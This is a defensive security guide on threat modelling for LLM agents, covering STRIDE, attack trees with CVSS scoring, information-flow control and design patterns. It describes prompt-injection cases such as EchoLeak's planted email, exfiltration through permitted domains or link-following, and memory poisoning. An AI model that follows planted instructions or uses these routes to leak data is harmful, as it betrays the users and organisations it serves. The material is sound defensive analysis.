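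The harm here is an action rather than a data leak like EchoLeak, so a search for ways that data can leave would miss it. Schneider also has teams check every session for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, but the customer service system could fail without any data leaving it, so this quick check can't replace the trace.

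### Does STRIDE miss these attacks?

Schneider gives three reasons why STRIDE, the checklist of six kinds of threat, can miss attacks like EchoLeak:

- No category covers an attacker's text that stays in the system and influences later reasoning.
- STRIDE treats the planted input and the data leak as separate threats, although one causes the other.
- It looks for something broken, such as a false identity or an altered program, while these attacks use the system's normal functions.

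The last reason is the weakest, because STRIDE's categories describe what an attacker achieves and don't require a faulty component. An outsider whose email makes Copilot use an employee's permissions gains access they shouldn't have, which is elevation of privilege, and the attack also becomes information disclosure once the data reaches the attacker's server. An analyst who checked for those two categories at the right places in the architecture could have classified both problems.

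The point about cause and effect concerns how people apply STRIDE. Many teams use it per element, examining each part of the diagram separately. Schneider partly concedes this. According to the guide, STRIDE exposes an EchoLeak-style attack when a team applies it to the whole path. According to the talk, STRIDE still works for the component-oriented aspects of an architecture.

The objection about persistent text is harder to answer. Tampering is the nearest category, but it means changing data without authority, and the EchoLeak attacker delivered the text by email, which anyone is allowed to send. An analyst could still find the problem under elevation of privilege, but none of the six categories prompts them to ask whether stored text might later act as an instruction.

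A long-standing variant, STRIDE per interaction, examines pairs of components that exchange data. An analyst using it would look at the point where the model's answer reaches the app, and could notice that the app requests addresses written by the model. But the analyst has to follow the whole path, not just examine this pair, to see that the text behind the address came from a stranger's email several steps earlier.

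Experiments give only limited support for moving from elements to pairs. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system with one variant or the other. The study compared the groups' precision (the proportion of reported threats that were correct) and productivity (the number of correct threats found in a given time). Neither measure differed significantly, but the study did not show that the variants were equivalent either. The original experiment, in Tuma and Scandariato's *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, also found no significant difference on these measures.

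With both variants, the students also identified fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds. This result may matter more for agents. If analysts of AI agents show the same pattern, they will be weak at identifying elevation of privilege, the category that best describes what the EchoLeak email achieved. But the home monitoring system may simply have contained fewer threats of these two kinds.

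The best evidence for following whole scenarios comes from two industrial case studies in *Finding security threats that matter*, where Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE with an extended version, eSTRIDE. Participants found the same number of threats in the same time, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Tuma and colleagues describe ordinary STRIDE as going through the diagram element by element and eSTRIDE as going through it by scenario. But eSTRIDE also adds an analysis of what is worth protecting and a more detailed diagram, and either could account for some of the improvement. None of these studies involved an AI agent.

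Shostack (2026) says in *PHANTOM-B* that STRIDE and data flow diagrams still apply to an entire system that contains a language model, and that the diagrams need no new symbols. Shostack accepts that STRIDE may miss some threats specific to language models, so PHANTOM-B adds eight prompts for the parts that use one, including prompt injection and over-reliance on the model. The prompts partly answer the objection about persistent text, because they make the analyst ask how someone could inject instructions. But the analyst applies them to each language model component, so a team that relied on them alone could repeat the mistake in Schneider's component review.

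Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) argues that STRIDE still works for AI, but that we can no longer assume each part of a system has a fixed role, because an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at the same time. In EchoLeak, the model read a stranger's email at one step and wrote a web address at the next. An analyst who gives the model a single label in the diagram, as a service that answers employees' questions, has no reason to ask what a stranger could make it write.

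## Ranking attack paths with attack trees and scores

After tracing several published attacks through its design, a team may have more open attack paths than it can close at once. An attack tree puts the paths in one diagram, and scores on each step can help the team decide what to fix first.

The earlier tree for the email assistant joined its four steps with a plain AND, which doesn't record their order. An ordered AND, often written SAND, requires one step to come before the next. Analysts used ordered steps informally until *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) gave them a precise mathematical meaning. A more exact tree for the assistant uses all three kinds of node:

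- SAND: an internal document reaches an outsider
  - AND: the context contains what the attack needs
    - OR: the attacker's text arrives
      - in an email
      - in a shared file
    - The document arrives
  - The model copies the document into something the assistant sends
  - OR: the data leaves
    - in a message to a stranger
    - in a message to a known contact
    - in a web request

The planted text and the document can enter the context in either order, so a plain AND joins them. In EchoLeak, a single search could retrieve both. The later steps have a fixed order because the model can't copy a document that isn't yet in its context.

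An attack–defence tree also shows the defender's measures. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) allows each node one countermeasure, which can have its own sub-steps. The other side can counter it in turn. To evaluate the tree, an analyst gives 1 to each basic step that works and 0 to each that doesn't. An attack step with a countermeasure gets 1 only if the attack works and the countermeasure fails.

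The assistant's recipient check belongs on the node "in a message to a stranger", which then gets 0. The OR node above it still gets 1, because the data can leave in a message to a known contact. If the team attached the check to the whole exit step, the tree would wrongly show the attack as blocked. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) formalises the attacker's and defender's choices separately, so an analyst can try different attacks against a fixed set of defences.

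The same bottom-up method works for other quantities. In Kordy and colleagues' example, a firewall blocks attacks on a server from outside. An insider who attacks it needs a network connection (€100) and a colleague's login (€200), while stealing the server costs €400. An AND node's cost is the sum of its children's costs, and an OR node's cost is the lowest of its children's costs, so the cheapest attack costs €300. The question has to be exact, because "What does the attack cost?" leaves open whose costs to count, whether to take the minimum or the average, and whether the attacker can reuse a tool.

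### A healthcare assistant and three attacker goals

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) combine attack–defence trees with a standard scoring system for software flaws. They apply the method to a representative design for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application takes the questions, and a healthcare platform supplies patient records. The agent layer, called the orchestrator, plans tasks, calls tools and stores intermediate results. It can also use outside translators and medical knowledge bases. A language model writes the answers.

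They build a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access to those records. The steps in these trees come from their earlier STRIDE analysis of the same design, in which they treated every data flow across eight trust boundaries as a possible attack route. The steps include conventional attacks such as stealing logins, attacks on the model such as poisoning its training data, and attacks through text such as prompt injection.

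Each path has two stages joined by SAND. The preconditions, *P*, are alternative ways for the attacker to gain a foothold. The execution step, *V*, is what the attacker then does with it. For prompt injection, a foothold might be a stolen login, and the execution step is delivering the planted instructions.

Nagaraja and Bahsi chose trees over attack graphs, which usually need detailed configuration data that a team doesn't have early in development. For later stages, *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a tool that generates attack graphs from logical rules, to cover AI agents and known weaknesses of language models.

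### How the method scores a path

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. For each step at the bottom of a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a similar flaw in the CVE catalogue and borrow its ratings from version 3.1 of the system. If several flaws fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit. If none does, they adapt the ratings of a flaw with a similar point of attack. The step's exploitability, *E*, is then:

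*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The number 8.22 is a fixed constant. The other four factors have standard weights, and a higher weight means an easier attack.

| Factor | What it rates | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| *AV*, attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network (N) 0.85, adjacent network (A) 0.62, local (L) 0.55, physical (P) 0.20 |
| *AC*, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low (L) 0.77, high (H) 0.44 |
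| *PR*, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (N) 0.85, low (L) 0.62, high (H) 0.27 |
| *UI*, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | None (N) 0.85, required (R) 0.62 |

These privilege weights apply when an attack's effects stay inside one security domain, which Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout. *E* reaches its maximum of 3.89 for a low-complexity attack over the network that requires neither privileges nor a user's help.

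An OR node takes the maximum *E* of its branches, because the attacker can choose the easiest. An AND node takes the minimum, because the hardest requirement limits the attack. A complete path also takes a minimum:

*E*(path) = min(*E*(*P*), *E*(*V\**))

Here *E*(*P*) is the maximum over the alternative preconditions, and *V\** is the execution step after the analyst replaces its attack complexity with the rating that most of the preconditions have. A tie counts as high. The idea is that a foothold which depends on rare timing, for example, also makes the next step harder.

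The method adds impact only once, at the attacker's goal. A stolen login can lead to several goals, so adding its consequences at each step would count the same harm more than once. *C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high.

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The final score is the impact plus *E*(path), capped at 10. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* specifies rounding the result up to one decimal place.

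The next table gives the ratings for prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, in the order *AV*, *AC*, *PR*, *UI*. The last two columns show a set of defences that Nagaraja and Bahsi test later.

| Precondition | Ratings | *E* | Defence | *E* after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | N, L, L, N | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Compromised user device | N, L, N, N | 3.89 | Sessions tied to an approved device | 1.62 |
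| Malicious user | N, L, L, N | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role | 1.23 |
| Stolen API key | N, L, L, R | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercepted web session | N, H, N, N | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

Without defences, the compromised device sets *E*(*P*) at 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the injection step keeps its low complexity rating. That step and the whole path also score 3.89. This goal has a high loss of integrity and no other loss, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Adding exploitability and impact gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5 and is classed as High in CVSS.

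### A hardening example

Nagaraja and Bahsi use a smaller example to show how a defence changes the score. An attacker can use either of two preconditions, *p*₁ or *p*₂, both with low complexity. The execution step has the ratings (N, L, L, N):

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The team then hardens *p*₁, which raises its complexity to high. One precondition is now high and the other low. The tie counts as high, so the execution step becomes (N, H, L, N):

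8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.62

The execution step's score falls by 43%, although the team has changed neither that step nor *p*₂. An attacker who uses *p*₂ faces the same difficulty as before. Because a high complexity rating lowers the score, the tie rule tends to make the system look safer, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative.

The example doesn't give *E* values for the preconditions. If both start at 2.84, the majority rule gives the hardened path a score of 1.62, while the route through *p*₂ still scores 2.84. The rule also creates a tie when a second, difficult way in is added to a system with one easy way in. This can lower the score even though the attacker has gained an option.

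Scoring each route separately avoids both problems:

*E*(path) = max over *i* of min(*E*(*pᵢ*), *E*(*Vᵢ*))

*Vᵢ* is the execution step with the complexity of precondition *pᵢ*. This correction changes the small example but none of the path scores in Nagaraja and Bahsi's two comparisons of defences.

### Dominant paths and choke points

Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 have the same final score of 7.5 and the maximum exploitability of 3.89. Taking the maximum at every OR node makes this likely, because a single very easy step gives its whole group the maximum exploitability. The other two branches are interception of the web session, which scores 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, which scores 6.5.

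Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems and found little variation within each system. They averaged ratings from three language models and reviewed the results themselves, and the averaging may have removed some of the variation. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that CVSS can distinguish between attacks when analysts score whole paths, but their own undefended paths have similar scores, which weakens this argument for the method. They say the scores are similar because they chose network-accessible, high-impact scenarios with no defences. They recommend looking at how much a score changes after a defence is added and which steps produce it.

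The companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), ranks the attacks on medical procedures differently, rating likelihood from 1 to 5 according to the medical knowledge and technical skill an attacker needs. Prompt injection gets 4, while orchestration errors and model tampering get 2 to 3 because they often require inside access or detailed knowledge of the system. All three have the same CVSS exploitability. Intercepting the web session gets a likelihood of 3, at least as high as orchestration errors, but has the lowest CVSS exploitability of the five branches.

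The companion paper multiplies likelihood by an impact rating, also from 1 to 5.

| Risk to patients | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A hospital can see what to work on first more clearly from these ratings than from 13 identical scores. But the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, and the researchers had not yet carried out a planned expert review when they published.

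The trees are more useful for finding choke points, the parts of a design that many attack paths go through. Prompt injection appears under all three goals, and weak authentication appears in several branches. All seven ways to disrupt access share one group of preconditions: missing rate limits, poor session management, weak authentication, missing input checks and interfaces that accept unlimited requests.

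A shared group of preconditions may still need several fixes. Weak authentication and unlimited interfaces both score 3.89, so fixing authentication alone leaves the group's score unchanged. Fixing both lowers it only to 2.84, the score for both missing rate limits and missing input checks. A team should therefore check whether a choke point is one step that every path needs or a set of alternatives joined by OR.

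### Comparing sets of defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent each defence as a change to one or more CVSS ratings. For example, multi-factor login raises the privileges required, and human approval adds user interaction. Alerts and audits leave the score unchanged because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once, though they may limit the damage.

Each defence also has a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. Level 1 is a small configuration change that one engineer can make. Level 2 might involve adding a light software library, and level 3 requires several teams to work together. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme or ongoing work for staff, such as having people approve high-impact medical actions.

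They compare defences for two of the paths that interfere with medical procedures. The table shows *E*(path), with cost levels in brackets.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Orchestration errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Major preconditions only | 2.84 (3) | 2.84 (2–4) |
| All preconditions | 1.62 (2–3) | 1.62 (3–4) |
| Execution step only | 2.22 (1–3) | 1.62 (2–4) |
| Both stages | 1.62 (2–4) | 1.62 (3–4) |

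For prompt injection, hardening only the user's device has a limited effect because the attacker can still steal a login. Hardening all the preconditions lowers the score most. For orchestration errors, execution controls alone lower the score as much as hardening all the preconditions. These controls include a list of permitted tasks, a fixed task order and signed responses from other agents.

The cost levels don't show which option is better value, because they only rank effort and can't be added or divided. Hardening all the preconditions for prompt injection takes six defences at level 2 or 3, and the comparison lists this as "2–3". Hardening only the device takes one of those six, and the comparison lists it as "3". Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find the largest reduction per unit of cost, but a team would need its own estimates in staff time or money to work that out.

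Hardening both stages scores no better than hardening all the preconditions, because the path's score is the lower of two values. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid duplicating protection, though they still recommend human approval as a safeguard. A second barrier is worth more than the score shows whenever the first can fail. If two independent barriers each let through 10% of attacks, together they let through 1%, but taking the minimum still gives 10%.

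The prompt injection tree also leaves out an important route, injection through outside content alone. All five preconditions concern the channel that carries users' own prompts, and the tree requires one of them even for indirect injection. But someone who can edit an outside medical knowledge base needs no stolen login or compromised device, just as the EchoLeak attacker needed only an email address.

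Suppose the tree had a sixth precondition for outsiders who can write to such a source, with the same 3.89 that indirect injection has. Hardening the other five would leave this route open, so the path would stay at 3.89 if scored route by route. The majority rule would instead give 2.22, because three low ratings and three high ones make a tie. Execution controls would lower the path to 2.22 under either rule, and adding human approval would lower it to 1.62. The best option for prompt injection would then differ from the one in the published comparison.

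The assumed effect of each execution control is also uncertain. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that separating instructions from data with marked input fields raises attack complexity to high. This measure has cost level 1 and would by itself lower the prompt injection path's score to 2.22. But in role-spoofing experiments, Edelman and colleagues found that models often misidentify the source of text even when the software labels it.

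### How much the scores can support

A borrowed CVSS rating describes a known flaw in another product. It helps estimate how hard a similar flaw would be to exploit, but not whether the healthcare assistant has one. Choosing the matching flaw that is easiest to exploit raises the score further. The result may be a reasonable worst case for an early design with no defences.

Experts can also rate the same flaw differently. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) lists one flaw that the company rated as high complexity and low privileges, while NIST rated it as low complexity and no privileges. With the standard weights, *E* is 0.76 under the company's ratings and 1.83 under NIST's. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's method, a defence may change just one such rating by one level, so a disagreement between raters can be as large as the benefit of a defence.

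Second scores for the same flaw are also becoming rarer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST will no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation submitting a flaw has already provided one. A team that uses existing scores should record who assigned them.

Prompt injection is also hard to score because its success varies between attempts. Suppose a model follows planted instructions in half of all attempts, and one filter reduces that to 45% while another reduces it to 5%. CVSS rates attack complexity only as low or high, so an analyst could record the same change for both filters.

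OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, whose draft calls for a shift from exploitability to probability. It starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score, *B*, and excludes version 3.1 scores because the two versions have different structures. The analyst then rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

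*F* is the sum of the ten ratings. *T* reflects how far attacks have developed, from 0.50 for a theoretical flaw to 1.00 for one that attackers are using. *M* is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. For example, a flaw with *B* = 6.0 in an agent with *F* = 5 scores 6.6 if an attack has been demonstrated (*T* = 0.97) and mitigation is partial (*M* = 0.83).

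AIVSS still doesn't measure probability. Unpredictable behaviour is only one of the ten features, and even strong mitigation can't reduce the score by more than a third, a limit OWASP describes as provisional. The system also scores one vulnerability at a time, so a team would need an attack tree to see how several combine.

OWASP advises teams to treat its scores as a ranking of severity, not to average them, and to ignore small differences within a severity band. The same advice is useful for CVSS. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's comparison for prompt injection, the undefended path is High at 7.5, and all four sets of defences bring it to Medium, with scores from 5.3 to 6.5. Under OWASP's rule, the differences between those Medium scores alone wouldn't justify choosing one set over another.

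The maximum and minimum rules are less affected by this problem because they depend only on the order of the steps' scores. A team that is confident that stealing a login is easier than intercepting a session can identify the easier route without knowing how much easier it is. It can then change each doubtful rating in turn and check whether the same step still limits the path. If changing one rating changes the result, the team should investigate the step with that rating before spending money on a defence.

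A team that has measured bypass rates for its controls could put probabilities in the tree instead. But Kordy and colleagues warn that the bottom-up calculation is then valid only if the actions are independent. In the healthcare assistant, planted text that misleads the model may also lead it to write a reassuring summary for the clinician who has to approve the action. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the clinician's would then underestimate the attack's probability.

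## Design changes that break an attack path

A design change stops an attack on the email assistant if it removes any one link in the attack path. But the assistant also uses each link to do its job, so every such change makes it somewhat less useful.

### Removing one of three capabilities

A simple test for exposure to data theft is whether an agent has the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 cases reported between April 2023 and June 2025, in products including ChatGPT and GitLab's coding assistant. Vendors usually responded by blocking the way to send data out. Users who connect their own tools through MCP can't rely on such fixes, because they may create the combination themselves. GitHub's MCP server alone had all three capabilities, since it could read public issues, access private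 repositories and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy input, (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally.

| Property removed | The agent after the change | What it can no longer do | What stays open |
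|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Answer new customers | A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text or lose control of their account |
| B, sensitive access | Works in a test environment without real data | Use the employee's mail | Planted text can still cause unwanted actions inside the test environment |
| C, outside effects | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Write to strangers unattended | A trusted recipient may be the attacker |

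The last row describes the email assistant with its recipient check, which doesn't stop a leak to the supplier. To remove property C, the team would have to treat a recipient as trusted only for the documents that recipient is allowed to read.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomes the rule because the trifecta doesn't cover harmful actions that leak no data, but objects to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy input and changing state as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for example in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it means the rule works only if a team correctly identifies which systems are sensitive.

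Counting properties per session is also unreliable when an agent has long-term memory. One session might read a web page and save a note, and a later session might read the note, open private files and send mail. If the team treats memory as trusted, each session appears to have only two properties. Teams using the rule should therefore count memory as untrustworthy input unless they control what can enter it.

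Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, the agent could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems. Planted text may still be in the context, but the agent can't send out what it reads next. Meta acknowledges that the planted text could still lead to misinformation in the agent's answer.

### Planning before reading

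An agent that needs all three properties can still limit what outside text influences. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted input an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of models, so their six patterns restrict an agent to narrower tasks.

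| Pattern | How the agent works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it chooses, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
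| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another without tools reads outside text | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and isolated models | The data that the program handles |
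| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Any step before the deletion |

In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model refers to outside text only by variable name. It can output an instruction to put variable 1 in an email without receiving the contents of variable 1. Ordinary code fills in the value when it calls the tool.

For email and calendar assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute. With plan-then-execute, the employee's request would produce a fixed plan to read the supplier's email, search the documents and reply to the supplier. Planted text could no longer add a web request or a new recipient. The pattern doesn't protect the data passed between steps, though, so planted text could still affect the search terms and change which document the assistant quotes in its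 reply. The assistant also couldn't add a step if the email raised an unexpected question.

### Tracking where data came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES add that protection. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL combines the dual LLM pattern with tags on each piece of data, and an interpreter enforces policies about which data flows and tool calls are allowed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives each piece of data an integrity label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.

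When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's email, while the employee and a manager may read an internal document, so only the employee may read a text made from both. A policy that checks readers would stop the assistant from sending that text to the supplier, even though the recipient check would have allowed it.

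The same policy blocks a legitimate answer if the delivery terms are in a document that the supplier isn't allowed to read. Someone has to label the terms as readable by the supplier or approve the exception. A second kind of policy permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. A team can require outgoing messages to satisfy both policies or just one of them. Accepting either one allows more tasks, but it treats any decision to share data as intentional if trusted data led to it.

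FIDES puts a tool result in a variable when the result's label is more restrictive than the context's. The planner can open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted, and the policies then block some later actions. Alternatively, an isolated model can read the variable and return a restricted answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Planted text can make that answer wrong but can't put a new instruction in it.

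Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
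| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Most of FIDES's loss occurred because GPT-4o often struggled with variables, not because actions were blocked. Even with its checks off, FIDES averaged only 60.6%. The paper's summary reports a loss of only 6.3% from hiding information, which doesn't match these results and may refer to another model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, so a current model might lose less. Some failures are unavoidable under the policies, such as banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

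Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful injections against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers excluded attempts that the software had blocked, messages that the policy allowed and changes to text that didn't affect the agent's actions. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, although planted text could still corrupt a summary.

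Even with information flow control, someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the hidden data. The guarantees also assume correct labels and tools that behave as described, so information flow control wouldn't have stopped the Postmark package from adding a hidden recipient.

### Successors to CaMeL and FIDES

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison with unprotected agents unfair, because it requires the protected agent to work alone while assuming that a person would approve whatever the unprotected agent does. They propose counting the approvals an agent needs as well as the tasks it completes.

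Prudentia builds on FIDES and tells the planner which labels and policies apply, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Users can also endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But a user who endorses a malicious email removes the protection from everything the agent does with it.

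Other successors address weaknesses in CaMeL's rules. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies apply at particular moments and can't easily express requirements about a whole run, such as that something must eventually happen. It checks such requirements in advance using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents an interpreter with formally verified information flow control and identifies holes in CaMeL's defences by comparing the two systems. Its test agent covers only AgentDojo's banking tasks, and some kinds of task work only if the developer explicitly relaxes the defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input.

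### Credentials for one task

One narrower change limits what the agent can read without altering its overall design. Before the change, the email assistant's search tool might use an account that can open every company document. Afterwards, when the employee asks about delivery terms, the software issues a credential that opens only the supplier's folder and expires when the task ends. The search tool then can't open the payroll files, even if planted text leads the model to request them.

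The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) calls for credentials that expire when the job is complete and a fresh permission check on each request. Cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NSA in the US, wrote the guidance jointly. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

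The scope is hard to choose. If it's too narrow, the assistant can't finish the task, and if the model chooses it after reading the supplier's email, the attacker may influence the choice. Everything inside the scope also stays exposed. Some products offer a cruder version, such as the logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser, where the agent acts without the user's credentials and so can't do anything that needs an account.

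### Pinned tools

Without pinning, an agent accepts whatever description a tool's server provides. Pinning blocks any description that differs from the approved one, but the team gives up automatic updates and has to review each change.

Pinning the tool's description wouldn't have caught the Postmark package, which could start copying emails without changing its description. Where the package ran on a company's own computers, pinning the exact version of its code would have kept the earlier, harmless version in use. Version pinning doesn't work for a tool on someone else's server, because the operator can replace the code without the customer receiving anything to compare, so the team has to limit what data it sends to the tool. The joint guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions that the team regularly verifies, which is stronger than checking descriptions alone but still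 depends on what the team can inspect.

### Limits on where data can go

An egress allow-list limits an agent to a list of permitted destinations and is enforced by code outside the model. Requests to unlisted addresses fail, whereas without the list the agent can contact any address the model writes. Willison regards the ability to send data out as generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making an agent far less useful, although an agent that does open-ended web research would lose much of its value.

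The guarantee depends on what the listed destinations let people do. Willison (2026) describes several failures:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork permitted requests to Anthropic's own servers, so an attack could use the attacker's account there to receive the victim's files.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity listed a site where anyone can record incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list still contained an expired domain, which the researchers behind ForcedLeak registered themselves.
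- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could send data out when the user opened them.

An entry on the list should therefore specify the account and the type of request as well as the domain. For instance, an entry might let the email assistant download files from a storage service but not upload them to an account the company doesn't own.

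Limiting an agent to exact addresses is stricter but also has gaps. Claude's web tool could visit only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a site whose links stood for letters, and Claude spelled out the user's name, city and employer by following them in order. Anthropic closed this route by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also makes ordinary browsing harder.

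### Write protection for memory

If outside text can enter long-term memory, closing the session doesn't end the attack. A simple protection is to have the software block memory writes once the context contains outside content. This would have stopped the ChatGPT attack in which a website planted instructions for later conversations. But it would also prevent an assistant from remembering a supplier's new delivery address from an email unless an employee saved it separately.

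Labels are a less restrictive option. In FIDES's formal model, data that a tool writes inherits the labels of the action and the information behind it. If the software kept those labels between sessions, a note based on a stranger's email would still be untrusted months later. The assistant could use the note to answer a question but not to justify a payment. This protection fails if a summary or an export drops the label.

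Write protection also has to cover other files that influence later sessions, such as the agent's settings. Neither approach removes harmful entries already in the agent's memory, so a team that adds protection to an existing agent should also review or clear that memory.

### Human approval

Human approval leaves the earlier steps in the attack path in place but requires a person to approve the harmful action before the agent takes it. Meta relies on approval when an agent needs all three of the properties Meta restricts, and Prudentia does so when no policy permits an action. Approval allows flexible exceptions, but it guarantees only that a person had a chance to refuse the action.

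Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Anthropic's figures, reported by Willison, suggest that this is a serious problem. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, testers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

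The study supports a feature that Anthropic sells, and paid participants may take less care with a test project than with their own work. Even so, a refusal rate this low makes it hard to treat routine approval as a strong barrier. The second model would also have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Users might judge approval requests better if the requests were fewer and clearer, which is one reason to combine approval with information flow control. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often an agent interrupts its user but not how well the user judges each request, because they assumed that people would approve the requests in successful tasks. For the email assistant, a useful approval screen would show the recipient, the full message and the source of any internal text. Code would have to generate the screen so that planted text couldn't change what the employee sees.

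### What the government guidance asks for

The NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 30 April 2026. It covers some of these changes in detail and others only loosely.

| Design change | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Removing a capability | No rule about combinations, but agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Separating planning from outside content | Explicit limits on planning, and separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act |
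| Information flow control | Agents should consider how far to trust each source, with no request for enforced labels |
| Narrow credentials | Minimum permissions, expiring credentials and a check on each request |
| Pinned tools | An approved list of tools and versions |
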